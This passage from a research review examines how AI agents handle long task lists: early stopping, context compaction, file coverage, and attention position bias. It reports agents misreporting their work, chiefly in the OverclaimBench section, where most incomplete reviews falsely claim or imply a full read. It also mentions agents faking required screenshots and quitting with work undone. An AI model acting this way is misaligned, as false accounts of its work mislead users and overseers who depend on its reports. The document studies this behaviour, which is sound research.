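- **Tool interface.** In the main harness, the model wrote its calls as structured text and worked through a layer of documented procedures and scripts. In Codex, it called the business operations directly.
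- **Context management.** Codex used its own automatic compaction instead of the benchmark's.
- **Provider route.** The requests reached the model through a different service.

To isolate a cause, the researchers would have to change one of these at a time.

The comparison is also limited as evidence about early stopping because it used finance tasks. In the main harness, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 93.7% of the local goals in the smallest finance tasks and 85.8% in the largest, while its rate of complete success fell from 66.7% to zero. So when it failed in finance, it had usually done most of the list but got something wrong or left out a final step, such as reviewing or publishing the accounts. Its success rate in Codex suggests that it finished this last part much more reliably there, but doesn't show whether Codex would have kept it from quitting after 11 of 81 pages. Repeating the comparison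 on the document tasks, where the model completed only 40.6% of pages in the largest band, would be a better test.

Other evidence suggests that models often do best in their maker's own harness. *WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 114 computer tasks that require both a graphical desktop and a command line. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 35.1% of tasks in Codex but 14.9% in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 passed 41.2% in Claude Code but 13.2% in Codex. These figures don't measure stopping directly, because success depends on many things besides persistence.

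### Why do runs with compaction look better?

In SkillHorizon, runs with at least one compaction did much better than runs without any, even though compaction discards detail. They completed 71.3% of local goals and succeeded 41.1% of the time, compared with 37.0% and 23.4% for runs without compaction. SkillHorizon compared runs by the same model in the same environment and workload band, so the gap isn't simply due to compaction being more common with better models or in easier environments.

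The main explanation is that only long runs reach compaction. An agent that quits early never fills its context, so its run counts as one without compaction. Runs with compaction averaged 1,159 tool calls, compared with 303 for runs without it.

This effect can be large even if compaction makes no difference to the work. Suppose half of the runs quit after 10% of the list, the other half finish it, and the context fills up halfway through the list. The runs with compaction then all complete 100% of the list, and those without it complete 10%. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias. Patients who receive a treatment late in an illness must have survived until then, so the treatment can seem to prolong life even if it does nothing.

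A comparison within runs is fairer because it includes only agents that reached compaction. In 1,518 runs, the researchers looked at operations that needed earlier results. When those results were still fully in context, the environment accepted the agent's first attempt 84.5% of the time. When compaction had removed them, it accepted 77.2%. After further attempts, the figures were 91.8% and 89.8%, so agents recovered most of the difference, but they needed about twice as many extra checks. In document tasks, acceptance on the first attempt fell further, from 87.3% to 67.6%.

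These figures suggest that compaction modestly reduces performance when later items depend on earlier ones. They may also reflect the difficulty of the goals, since those that rely on removed results may be harder than the others. If the items are independent, such as fifty unrelated files, an agent may seldom need the details that a summary leaves out.

### Stopping just before the end

Some agents stop because they wrongly think they have finished. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 46 long command-line tasks, such as repairing a data pipeline or reproducing a research result. A program scored each run from 0 to 1 by checking several subtasks, and a run counted as solved if it scored at least 0.95. The agent couldn't see all the checks.

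In 124 unsolved runs, the agent ended the run itself. The researchers call 14 of these "false finishes" because the agent had scored at least 0.75 but stopped without meeting the remaining checks. Kimi K2.7 Code, for example, stopped on a database task with a score of 0.92.

Half of the false finishes came from one task, on which seven models stopped with scores between 0.80 and 0.87 and about 20 minutes left. Their scores were so close that they probably all missed the same hidden requirement. That suggests they didn't check their work thoroughly, or perhaps that the requirement was unclear, and the length of the task may not have been a factor.

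The other 110 runs stopped with lower scores. Kimi K2.6 averaged 0.11 in the runs it ended itself, which is closer to abandoning the task. But a low score can also mean that the agent attempted every subtask and did most of them badly, so the score alone doesn't show how much work it skipped.

In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, running out of time was a much more common cause of failure than stopping early. Of the 660 unsolved runs that the researchers classified, 518 (79%) were still in progress when the 90-minute limit expired. In SkillHorizon, only 6% of unsuccessful runs exhausted their tool calls. Much of the difference probably comes from the budgets. SkillHorizon based each task's allowance on a successful run, whereas *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* gave long tasks a fixed time limit. An agent that might have quit after two hours can't do so if the harness stops it after 90 minutes.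 We therefore can't treat the share of failures due to quitting as a measure of the same tendency across benchmarks.

### Two runs that stopped without a visible obstacle

In one WeaveBench task, GPT-5.5 had to play five rounds of a word game and produce six files: lists of accepted and rejected words, three screenshots and other records of play. It completed the two word lists by step 23. At step 30, it considered in its reasoning whether submitting incomplete work might count as a failure, and concluded that it might be better than submitting nothing. It acknowledged in a report that the screenshots and one of the logs were missing, and ended the run at step 38 with about 160 steps still available. Li and colleagues found no technical obstacle that kept it from finishing the task.

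They suggest that the full list of required files had dropped out of the model's attention by step 30. This is doubtful, because the agent named the missing files in its own report. It could apparently still identify the remaining files when it stopped, so forgetting is a poor explanation for this run, though the report doesn't show why it stopped.

The case is what the researchers call a premature halt. Premature halts made up 18.0% of 1,735 failures by GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, about as many as faking a required screenshot (17.6%). The 1,735 failures include repeated runs and several reasoning settings, so 18.0% is not the chance that an agent will stop early on a new task.

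A research agent stopped even sooner. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight combinations of model and harness on 100 scientific research tasks each. Every task had six stages, from forming a hypothesis to reviewing a finished report, which the agent had to complete without human help. In one run, Qwen3.7-Max proposed a hypothesis, then said it was stopping after the first stage and was ready for the next instruction. The run lasted four turns and about 65 seconds, and the agent wrote no code and produced no result.

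Its closing words suggest it may have mistaken an autonomous task for a conversation. In another run, the same model started some forecasting programs in the background and asked what the user would like it to focus on next. Nobody was there to answer, so the harness shut down the unfinished programs. Fei and colleagues classify the first case as premature termination and the second as a failure to understand the environment, but in both the model handed control back to a user who didn't exist. An agent that makes this mistake stops at a natural break between stages, and telling it to continue might be enough to restart it. SkillHorizon's confirmation message guards against this misunderstanding, so the early stops there are harder to explain this way.

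The researchers also warn that their runs had fixed limits on time and tokens, which may have contributed to premature termination in general. But these limits can hardly explain an agent that stopped after 65 seconds. Premature termination was also uncommon. Together with two other types of failure to change course, it accounted for about 3% of the 12,712 recorded failures.

### Do these runs show an effect of position?

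Four studies show that agents leave items undone, but none shows how an item's position in the list affects its chance of being done. SkillHorizon varies the total workload and reports the share of goals completed in each run. Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench reports scores for whole tasks, and the WeaveBench and AutoResearch studies classify types of failure.

Their tasks also differ from a list of separate files, because later work often depends on earlier work. In SkillHorizon's document tasks, the longest chains of dependent pages have 2 to 4 stages in the smallest band and 18 to 35 in the largest. Suppose an agent gets each stage right 98% of the time when the previous one is right, and cannot repair a mistake. It would get a page at stage 4 right 92% of the time and a page at stage 35 right only 49% of the time, even if it were equally careful with both. Agents can repair some mistakes,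 so the loss would be smaller, but part of the fall from 90.4% to 46.8% may come from these dependencies.

Researchers could separate some of these effects with a full record of a run, because the record would show which items the agent attempted, in what order, and whether the agent ended the run or met an obstacle. Averages over whole tasks don't include this information.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) gives agents the same task under three arrangements of the context, keeping the number of steps constant while changing the amount of text. The tasks include updating account balances through a series of operations and applying a series of edits to a short text. This design can separate the number of steps from the length of the context, which usually grow together. But each task is a sequence of steps with a single final result, so success or failure at the end doesn't show how carefully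 the agent handled each item in a list.

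## Do agents read every item, and do they say when they have not?

The log of an agent's tool calls shows which files it opened, so researchers can compare what it read with what it told the user. Two groups did this in autumn 2026, one with folders of a few hundred files and the other with collections of up to 291,000 documents. Agents in both studies often left items unread without mentioning it.

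### Five folders that fit in the context window

The billing service with 100 source files is one of five scenarios in OverclaimBench, which Smyth and colleagues published in September 2026. The others involve 100 infrastructure files, a payments service with 221 files, 240 mathematical proofs awaiting sign-off, and a software team's backlog of 519 documents. In each, the agent had to write a one-page brief and say how it had scoped its review.

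Twelve models attempted each scenario 20 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three that involved code, which left 1,140 runs. Every folder fit in the context window of every proprietary model, and the largest took up 76% of the smallest window. (The researchers can't rule out that context limits affected the four open-weight models.)

A file counted as touched if a tool result contained even one line unique to that file, including a line returned by a keyword search. Even by this lenient test, the agent left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%).

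In that figure, a run that missed one file counts the same as a run that missed 239. An agent with a 99% chance of touching each file would touch all 240 proofs in 9% of runs. In a separate set of 600 runs without subagents, six of the models touched 86.9% of files on average, so the typical run missed fewer files than the headline figure might suggest. However, an agent can touch a file without reading all of it. Among runs that touched every file, 17.8% saw less than half of the lines.

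Smyth and colleagues also made the scenarios deliberately demanding, with larger folders and evidence spread across more files, partly because simpler folders did not reliably produce the behaviour. The 67.9% therefore shouldn't be read as the failure rate for file reviews in general.

### What the agents told the user

Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, used a list of the untouched files to judge what each incomplete review said about its coverage. Of the 774 reviews, 52.8% claimed a full read, 27.5% didn't mention the untouched files and 19.6% admitted to them. Smyth and colleagues call the first two groups, 80.4% of the total, misleading. The misleading share ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

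| Model | Runs that left a file untouched | Of these, claimed a full read | Didn't mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 73.6% | 1.9% | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 57.6% | 37.3% | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59.0% | 0% | 41.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 64.0% | 18.7% | 17.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78% | 56.4% | 39.7% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82% | 34.1% | 56.1% | 9.8% |
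| Grok 4.6 | 82% | 9.8% | 65.9% | 24.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 55.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% |

Some of the claims were plainly false. Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proofs but reported that it had read all of them in full. Claude Opus 5 opened 175 of the payments service's 221 files but wrote that it had read all 221, "not a sample". Other reports misled more subtly, by omission. GPT-5.6 Terra truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" but did not mention that it had read text from only 136 of them.

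When agents had read less than a tenth of the material, they falsely claimed to have reviewed everything about as often as when they had read nearly all of it.

The results depend on the judge, so the researchers had it assess each incomplete run eight times. All eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of cases, and most disagreements were about whether the agent had claimed in its review to have read everything or had just not mentioned that it hadn't. Both count as misleading, so these disagreements barely change the 80.4% figure. However, repeating the verdicts only tests the judge's consistency, and would not reveal an error it makes every time.

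The 52.8% is the share of incomplete reviews that claimed to be complete. A user who has just read such a claim needs the reverse figure, the share of such claims that are false. We don't know how many of the 366 runs that touched every file also claimed a full read. Even if all of them did, 409 of 775 claims would be false, or 53%. (The two percentages are close by coincidence.)

In *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long patient-advocacy cases, 233 of the 717 final summaries that clearly claimed completion (32%) came from runs that hadn't reached all the required outcomes. Some of those agents may not have known that anything was missing, since agents most often left cases unfinished because they didn't find the route to the outcome. An agent reviewing a folder can more easily check whether it has missed anything, because one command lists everything in the folder.

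Search agents have a similar problem with the conditions in a question, which are like a very short task list. Asked for a novelist who meets five conditions, an agent might confirm three and then answer. Ko and colleagues (2026) call this kind of failure illusory completion, and *SearchAtlas* (2026) cites their work as evidence that search agents may answer with some conditions unchecked. *SearchAtlas* proposes measuring the share of a question's conditions that the agent used in the searches supporting its answer.

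### What did the unread files cost?

Each OverclaimBench scenario has one to four planted defects. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to identify it, and 1.8% of the time when they hadn't.

Runs that touched every file missed 32.4% of the defects. Among runs that skipped files, those that admitted it missed 76.8%, those that falsely claimed a full read missed 58.2%, and those that didn't mention it missed 42.0%.

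These rates pool all the scenarios, and the proof review had both more admissions and defects that were harder to detect, so the rates don't show that honest agents do worse work. Agents find defects by reading, and a false claim of full coverage doesn't change how many they find, but it does make the user less likely to check the items the agent skipped.

### Giving part of the work to subagents

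Smyth and colleagues tested whether delegation helps by running six Claude and GPT models on the same five scenarios under two instructions. One required the agent to use subagents for substantial parts of the review, and the other prohibited subagents. Each condition had 600 runs. A file counted as touched if the main agent or a subagent saw a distinctive line from it.

| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
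|---|---|---|
| Files touched, on average | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Lines read, on average | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Runs that left a file untouched | 342 | 195 |
| Of these, misleading | 276 (80.7%) | 183 (93.8%) |
| Of these, admitted the gap | 66 | 12 |

Delegation clearly improved coverage, and agents found many more defects, but the reviews that remained incomplete were more often misleading. This increase came from the Claude models. The rate for the GPT models was already above 90% and did not change significantly.

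The rise from 80.7% to 93.8% could have happened without delegation making any agent less honest, because both percentages count only incomplete reviews, and delegation changed which runs produced them. If delegation most helped the agents that were most likely to admit a gap, their reviews would become complete and drop out of the calculation, leaving a higher share of misleading reviews among the rest. Across all runs, the chance of receiving a misleading review fell from 46% to 31%.

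Claude Sonnet 5 is an exception. It produced 45 misleading reviews without subagents and 48 with them, although its incomplete reviews fell from 74 to 57. This may be because the main agent sees only what its subagents report and may pass on their claims. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic has acknowledged this behaviour in Claude Opus 5.

### Searching collections that are too large to read at once

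*MExAS* (Zhang, Roth and Wolfson, November 2026) tested agents on much longer lists. Its benchmark has ten collections, each with 4,676 to 290,956 documents, from fact-checking, programming, law and medicine. Agents have to find every document that meets a condition, such as every clinical note that contains a medical error. Usually about 4% to 5% of the documents match.

They tested GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Codex, and Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code with the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 as its subagents. The table shows recall, the share of matching documents that the agent returned, averaged over the ten tasks.

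| Agent | 100 documents | 10% of the collection | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.2% | 80.0% | 62.8% | 48.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 53.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.4% | 84.2% | 81.9% | 81.2% |

All three agents could recognise matches in a small set of documents. As the collection grew, the GPT agents returned a much smaller share of the matching documents, while Claude's recall hardly changed after the 10% mark.

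The main difference was how they searched. The GPT agents typically read a small sample, wrote a rule-based program to spot matches, ran it over the whole collection and refined it after checking some of the results. In the largest task, which was to find statements contradicted by an accompanying passage, GPT-6.1 Sol first printed 295 documents, then wrote rules to detect conflicting numbers, dates, actions and negations. In one run on the full collection, the model received no distinctive text from 287,809 of the 290,956 documents. It found 2,057 of the 11,638 contradictions, or 18%.

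Rules miss whatever their author didn't anticipate. In one fact-checking example, a claim swapped the ratings that two reviewers had given. GPT-6 Astra's filter looked for words in the claim that were missing from the evidence. Both ratings appeared in the evidence, so the filter let the claim through. In the programming task, GPT-6.1 Sol ran submitted solutions on each problem's sample tests. But 221 of the 305 faulty submissions passed all the sample tests, and GPT-6.1 Sol missed 197 of those.

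GPT-6.1 Sol also read fewer documents when there were more to check. On the contradiction task, it saw at least half the distinctive text of 4,510 documents when given a quarter of the collection, but of only 1,338 when given all of it. A fixed limit on reading would have kept the number roughly constant, so the drop resembles Gemini's results on the booking tasks, where the size of the job seemed to change how the agent worked from the start.

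Claude Opus 5.5 used subagents in 99 of 100 runs on the half-size collections, with a median of 56.5 per run. On the full contradiction task, it divided the documents into 179 chunks and told its subagents to judge every record themselves, without scripts. Its recall was 79.7%, more than four times that of GPT-6.1 Sol.

Agents can still misjudge items they have read. The subagents in that run marked 5,161 records as contradictions they were unsure about. Opus checked 30 of these, judged about 23 to be real, and kept all 5,161. This raised recall from 68.0% to 79.7% but lowered precision, the share of returned documents that match, from 67.5% to 54.9%. On a legal task about misquoted court rulings, Opus and its subagents saw most of the text of 81% of documents but found only 34.2% of the matches. On some other tasks, Opus filtered by keyword first and gave its subagents only excerpts.

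### A cheap model that reads everything

Zhang and colleagues also wrote a simple program that sent every document to GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model, in batches of up to 20. On half-size collections, the program had 80.8% recall, close to Claude Opus 5.5's 81.9%. Running all ten tasks once cost about $29 with the program, compared with $36 for GPT-6.1 Sol, $173 for GPT-6 Astra and $317 for Opus.

The program's precision was lower, at 43.5% versus 61% to 65% for the agents, so a user would have to discard more wrong answers. (All of these figures are probably too low, because a stronger model that reviewed 1,000 of the agents' apparent false positives attributed 58.5% of them to errors in the original datasets.) But the program shows that cost didn't force the GPT agents to leave most documents unread. Codex also has a tool for launching subagents, although the GPT models in OverclaimBench never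 used it unless instructed to in the prompt.

The agents that read the least were also the least likely to say so. In 184 of 200 runs on half-size collections, the GPT agents did not acknowledge in their final message that the search might be incomplete. Claude Opus 5.5 acknowledged this in 72 of 100 runs and mentioned a limitation of its method in another 27.

These figures aren't directly comparable with OverclaimBench's. In *MExAS*, the agent had to produce a file of answers and wasn't asked to describe its coverage, so it is less surprising that agents left this out. Some of the 184 messages also come from runs on small collections, where the agent had seen most of the text.

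### When is a sample or a rule good enough?

Whether leaving items unread is a shortcut depends on what the user wants. If the user wants to know roughly how common contradictions are, the agent can read a random sample of 300 documents. In a collection where 4% of documents match, this gives an estimate within about 2 percentage points 95% of the time, so reading the other 290,000 would be a waste. But the sample would contain only about 12 of the 11,638 matching documents, so it would not be enough for a user who wants every contradiction.

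Rules work when a document's wording determines whether it matches. A program can reliably find every file that mentions a particular function, probably more so than a model reading each one. Whether a passage contradicts a statement usually depends on meaning, which is much harder to capture in rules. *MExAS* also instructed agents to decide each record from its own passage. An agent can technically do that with a program, but it should then check how well the program's rules work.

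Such a check can require little reading. In the GPT-6.1 Sol run above, the agent returned 3,260 documents and rejected 287,696. Of those rejected, 9,581 (3.3%) were contradictions, so a random sample of 300 would have contained about ten. Reading that sample, roughly as many documents as the agent printed at the start, would probably have shown that the rules were missing most of the answers.

Even if such a sample of 300 turned up no matches, the true share of matches could be as high as about 1% at the 95% confidence level. In this collection, that would be about 2,900 missed contradictions, a quarter of the total.

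Claude Opus 5 did a reasonable partial review in OverclaimBench. It read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, including all 29 that authors had reworked, and found two of the three defects. It said in its report that the main gap was the 113 unread proofs in another folder. A user could disagree with its choice of proofs, but would know which ones still needed checking.

### Instructions to open files one at a time

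A user can prohibit sampling by specifying the method. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) used a benchmark called BS-Bench to test whether models follow such instructions. Agents in the benchmark can open files individually or send them all to a batch tool. Six models checked 50 files, with ten sessions for each version of the request.

When the request was simply to "check these files", none of the models opened any of them individually. This version of the request may not have stated the one-at-a-time rule, in which case using the batch tool was legitimate. But Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the rule in all ten of these sessions, which suggests that it had received the rule in some form.

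The version that told models not to read in batches is easier to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o mini opened every file individually, Gemini 2.5 Flash opened 93%, Mistral Small 90%, Llama 3.3 70B 10% and GPT-4o none. So the ban worked for most of these models, which are now old. In another experiment, removing the batch tool raised the average from 0% to 74.7%, and one correction mid-session fixed the problem in all 30 sessions that used the plain request.

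Shin also asked nine people to identify compliant sessions from the agents' written answers alone. The majority recognised none of the 15 compliant ones. Shin argues from information theory that nobody can detect the gap from text, but the proof assumes that any behaviour the text doesn't predict is independent of the text, so it shows only that readers can't recover information that isn't there. In practice, written answers can contain clues, though they are far less reliable than a log of tool calls. Language models classified the same sessions correctly 40% to 53% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing among the three options.

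### Where were the unread items?

None of these studies reports how the chance of reading an item changes with its place in the list. OverclaimBench describes unread files by folder or type, and Smyth and colleagues plan to share the files and code only with vetted researchers.

The few runs that Smyth and colleagues describe in detail suggest that some agents choose what to read by importance. In the proof review, Claude Opus 5 read everything in the "reworked" folder, although it comes last alphabetically, but only about a quarter of "carried" and 5 of the 58 proofs in "contributed". In a review of the payments service, the same model reported reading all of the "api", "core", "handlers", "jobs" and "workflows" folders, which are spread across the alphabet, and running keyword searches on files that seemed less risky. Smyth and colleagues selected these runs to illustrate types of report,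 so the runs can't establish a general pattern.

Position matters more clearly in online shopping. *CAVEAT* (2026) tests agents that have to buy the best product in a simulated shop whose design steers them towards worse ones. In its hardest tasks, the search results filled 88 pages and the best product was far down. All 50 failed runs by GPT-5.6 Sol ended on page 1, where the agent bought an acceptable but inferior product. These runs stopped at the start of a list, though, rather than late in it. The figure also covers only failures, and an agent that never leaves page 1 is bound to fail when the best product is on a later page. Nobody had asked the agent to inspect every product, and a shopper may reasonably expect the best matches to come first.

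*MExAS* could provide a better test because its data and run logs are public. Each document has a random file name, so its place in an alphabetical listing is unrelated to its difficulty. The logs of Claude's subagents are probably the most useful. In the contradiction task, each of the 179 chunks contained between 771 and 1,696 records, and a subagent had to label every one. Researchers could compare accuracy at the start and end of each chunk, provided that Opus didn't sort the records by content when it made the chunks. Zhang and colleagues don't report this comparison. The gaps in coverage show that agents leave items unread, but they don't yet show a position effect.

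## Does attention favour some places in a list over others?

Language models combine information from different tokens through a mechanism called attention, and they make more use of some parts of their context than others. An item's position in the text could therefore affect how well a model handles it. In current models this effect is usually small, and it mostly harms the handling of items in the middle of a text rather than at the end.

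### How attention works

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called a vector, and updates these vectors in a series of layers. In each layer, attention updates a token in four steps:

1. The model computes a "query" vector for the token and a "key" vector for every token it can see.
2. It multiplies the query by each key to get a score, which is higher for tokens that are more relevant to this one.
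3. A function called the softmax turns the scores into weights. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the weights add up to 1.
4. The model averages the information from all these tokens according to their weights and adds the result to the token's own vector.

A token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it, a rule called the causal mask. If a prompt contains fifty files, the tokens in the first file can't attend to those in the last, but the model's answer comes after all the files and can draw on any of them.

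### How extra text dilutes attention

Because the weights add up to 1, extra text takes weight away from the tokens that matter. Suppose a text has n tokens, and the score of one relevant token exceeds the score of each of the n − 1 others by 8. Its weight is

e⁸ / (e⁸ + n − 1).

Since e⁸ is about 2,981, the weight is about 0.75 in a text of 1,000 tokens, 0.23 in one of 10,000 tokens and 0.03 in one of 100,000 tokens. To keep the weight at 0.75, the token's lead would have to grow by about 2.3 each time the text became ten times longer.

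Text that resembles the relevant token takes much more attention away from it than ordinary text does. A second token with the same high score takes as much weight as 2,981 ordinary tokens, so in the 1,000-token text it would lower the first token's weight from 0.75 to 0.43.

Liu (2026) found this difference in small open models in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*. Each prompt contained a statement giving a secret code for a common noun, such as "river", and asked for that code. When neutral text filled the rest of the prompt, a model with 1.5 billion parameters was right at least 96% of the time, even with 32,000 tokens. When the filler was similar statements, some of which gave a different code for the same noun, accuracy fell to 11–21% in prompts of 8,000 tokens or more.

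Across five models, the attention weight on the correct statement explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how much performance fell, while length explained 2% to 8%. Liu measured attention without changing it, so this is a correlation. In prompts of up to about 2,000 tokens, statements about other nouns reduced performance only a little. Fifty invoices with different numbers may therefore reduce performance much less than several conflicting versions of one invoice.

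### What the example leaves out

A real model has many attention heads in every layer, and each head computes its own set of weights. If one head gives little weight to a relevant token, another may give it more. Scores also vary between tokens, and a relevant passage usually has more than one useful token.

Training can sharpen attention too, by increasing the gaps between scores. Hayase and Karakida (2026) prove in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* that how much sharpening a longer text needs depends on how many tokens have scores close to the highest one. But if scores stay within fixed limits, the softmax must spread its weight more and more evenly as the text grows, as *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves. The paper also shows that an alternative to the softmax, which can give irrelevant tokens a weight of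 exactly zero, avoids this problem.

In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters to find the document that answers a query, then measured how its attention was diluted in longer contexts. With 500 documents in the context, the right document supplied 91% of the output of a key attention layer. With 10,000 documents, or about a million tokens, it supplied 1%.

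This is a steeper fall than the formula gives. If scores stayed the same, a weight of 0.91 among 500 documents would still be about 0.34 among 10,000. The two measures aren't identical, but that can't account for such a large difference. The right document's score also fell as the collection grew, and many of the other documents were deliberately similar to it. The researchers had trained the model on collections of only 256 documents, so the largest test collection was about 40 times bigger.

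With 5,000 documents, at least one head in that layer ranked the right document first for 33% of queries, but the sum of all the heads' scores ranked it first for only 6%. Multiplying the scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of documents raised the model's accuracy on 10,000 documents from 0.2% to about 17%. So dilution caused much of the failure, and changing the attention formula can partly reverse it.

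Dilution does not favour any place in the text, because the formula gives the relevant token the same weight whether it comes first, last or in between.

### Why the start and the end have an advantage

The causal mask gives early tokens an advantage even when all the attention scores are equal. Suppose a text has three tokens, and each layer replaces every token with the average of itself and the tokens before it. After one layer, the third token is an equal mix of all three original tokens. The second is an equal mix of the first two, so when the third token averages again, it also takes in the first token through the second. After two layers, the third token is a mix of 61% the original first token, 28% the second and 11% the third.

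Real models have residual connections, so each layer adds its result to a token's existing vector instead of replacing it. This helps the most recent token keep its own information. If each layer keeps half of the old vector and takes the other half from the average, the shares after two layers are 32%, 24% and 44%. The middle token now has the least influence, so the pattern of influence is U-shaped.

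The model's position encoding, which represents the order of tokens, can add to the advantage of recent text. One such method, ALiBi, subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, combined the effects of the mask, the residual connections and the position encoding to predict how much each place in a text influences the output. Measured against 30 combinations of model and dataset, their predictions had an average error about 85% smaller than those of an earlier theory, which left out residual connections and predicted that the first token would eventually receive all the weight.

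The U shape exists before a model has learned anything. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, found it in a 24-layer network with random weights. It was nearly identical with and without RoPE, a common position encoding that researchers often blame for the preference for recent text. The trained network still had the broad U, but it also had spikes of influence at the boundaries between documents. This suggests that a model reading a list of files may treat some files differently from others, and the start of each file differently from its middle.

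Influence is not the same as accuracy, since a trained model can learn to give a relevant token a high score wherever it is. Chowdhury presents the U as a starting point for training rather than a limit. Several results support this:

- *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) reports that further training on long texts made a Hunyuan model much better at using information from the middle.
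- *Make Position Uninformative* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that raised the accuracy of Vicuna-7B, an older open model, by up to 18 percentage points for documents in the middle. It also improved the worst position in all six models in a wider test.
- *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026) describes a way to increase attention to chosen passages without retraining. Applying it to the middle passages removed the dip in accuracy in Qwen3 models.

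The last result is the best evidence here that attention causes part of the dip, because the researchers changed attention directly.

### From "lost in the middle" to current models

Liu, Lin and colleagues made this weakness widely known in their 2023 paper *Lost in the Middle*. They gave models a question and 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer, and varied the position of that passage. The models, which included GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude-1.3, usually did best when it came first or last. Moving it could lower GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy by more than 20 points. In the worst cases with 20 or 30 passages, the model scored below the 56.1% it achieved from memory, without any passages.

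The size of the effect depended on the task. When the researchers replaced the passages with up to 300 pairs of random codes and asked for the partner of one code, Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect wherever the pair appeared in the list. Some other models, including GPT-3.5-Turbo, still did worst when the pair was in the middle.

The effect is much smaller in recent models. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 20 documents in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, placing the document with the answer 1st, 5th, 10th, 15th or 20th. They used 500 questions in each of four languages. The table shows the difference in accuracy between the best and worst places.

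| Model, without extended reasoning | English | Average of four languages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 points | 8.0 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 points | 4.1 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 points | 3.2 points |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 points | 4.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 points | 2.2 points |

Most models still had a faint U shape. But a gap of 2 points is only about ten questions out of 500, so chance could explain much of the gap in the largest models.

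Extended reasoning flattened the curve further, making the accuracy of two DeepSeek models nearly the same at every place. The researchers also examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with reasoning than without. In about two thirds of these, reasoning helped the model compare conflicting documents or identify the most relevant one.

We can't attribute the whole improvement since 2023 to better models. The 19 other documents in the new study were random, whereas Liu, Lin and colleagues chose passages that were as relevant to the question as possible without containing the answer. Random documents draw less of a model's attention away from the answer, so the new test is probably easier.

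A model that can find a fact equally well wherever it appears among 20 documents may still check some of them less carefully than others when it has to report on all 20.

### Locating and keeping track of items

Models may also be able to identify the items in a list but not their positions. Zhang and colleagues call models' failure to find items near the end of a list the Position Curse. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was wrong 27% of the time when it had to name the second-to-last of the letters X, V, Z, Y without reasoning first.

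The models could count the items. Qwen3.5-9B always gave the right length for lists of up to 20 letters. It identified the letter at a given position in a 20-letter list 83.9% of the time when counting from the start, but 16.1% of the time when counting from the end. The researchers suggest that a model numbers each item as it reads, which makes counting forward easy. Counting backward requires subtracting one position from another, which may be hard to do in a single pass.

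Reasoning helped larger models. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B improved from 63% to 94% across forward and backward questions when it could write up to 256 tokens of reasoning, but it still made frequent errors on the backward ones.

This weakness could matter if a user tells an agent to redo the last twelve files, or if the agent has to find its place after an interruption. But it would cause the agent to pick the wrong files, not to check them less thoroughly. An agent can avoid the problem by selecting files by name or with a short program.

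Older models also had trouble keeping track of what was already on a list. In *Attention Overflow*, Sileo (2024) asked models to suggest something missing from a list, such as a number from a shuffled range or a film that a user hadn't yet mentioned. At around 100 items, the leading models of mid-2024 started suggesting items that were already on the list. Sileo argues that the task is hard because the model has to attend to every item at once to avoid a repetition.

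An agent faces a similar task when it has to work out which of 100 files it hasn't opened yet. If it made the same mistake, it would open some files twice or miss a few scattered ones. That would look different from a run in which it opened the first 40 and stopped. A program could also find the unopened files by comparing the list of files with a log of opened ones, without relying on the model's attention.

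### The "cognitive fatigue" index

Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, propose an index that is meant to detect when a model's output is getting worse. It combines three measurements, each converted to a scale from 0 to 1:

- How little attention the model gives to the original prompt (40% of the index).
- How far the uncertainty of its next-token predictions is from a normal range (35%).
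- How far its internal vectors have moved from where they were at the end of the prompt (25%).

The experiments don't test any explanation for late shortcuts, although the name suggests one. The researchers call the term an analogy rather than a claim about what models experience, and the index mainly detects repetitive text. The nine models had 1 to 13 billion parameters, and most of the experiments used OPT-2.7B, a 2022 model. Outputs were at most 120 tokens long, which is shorter than many files.

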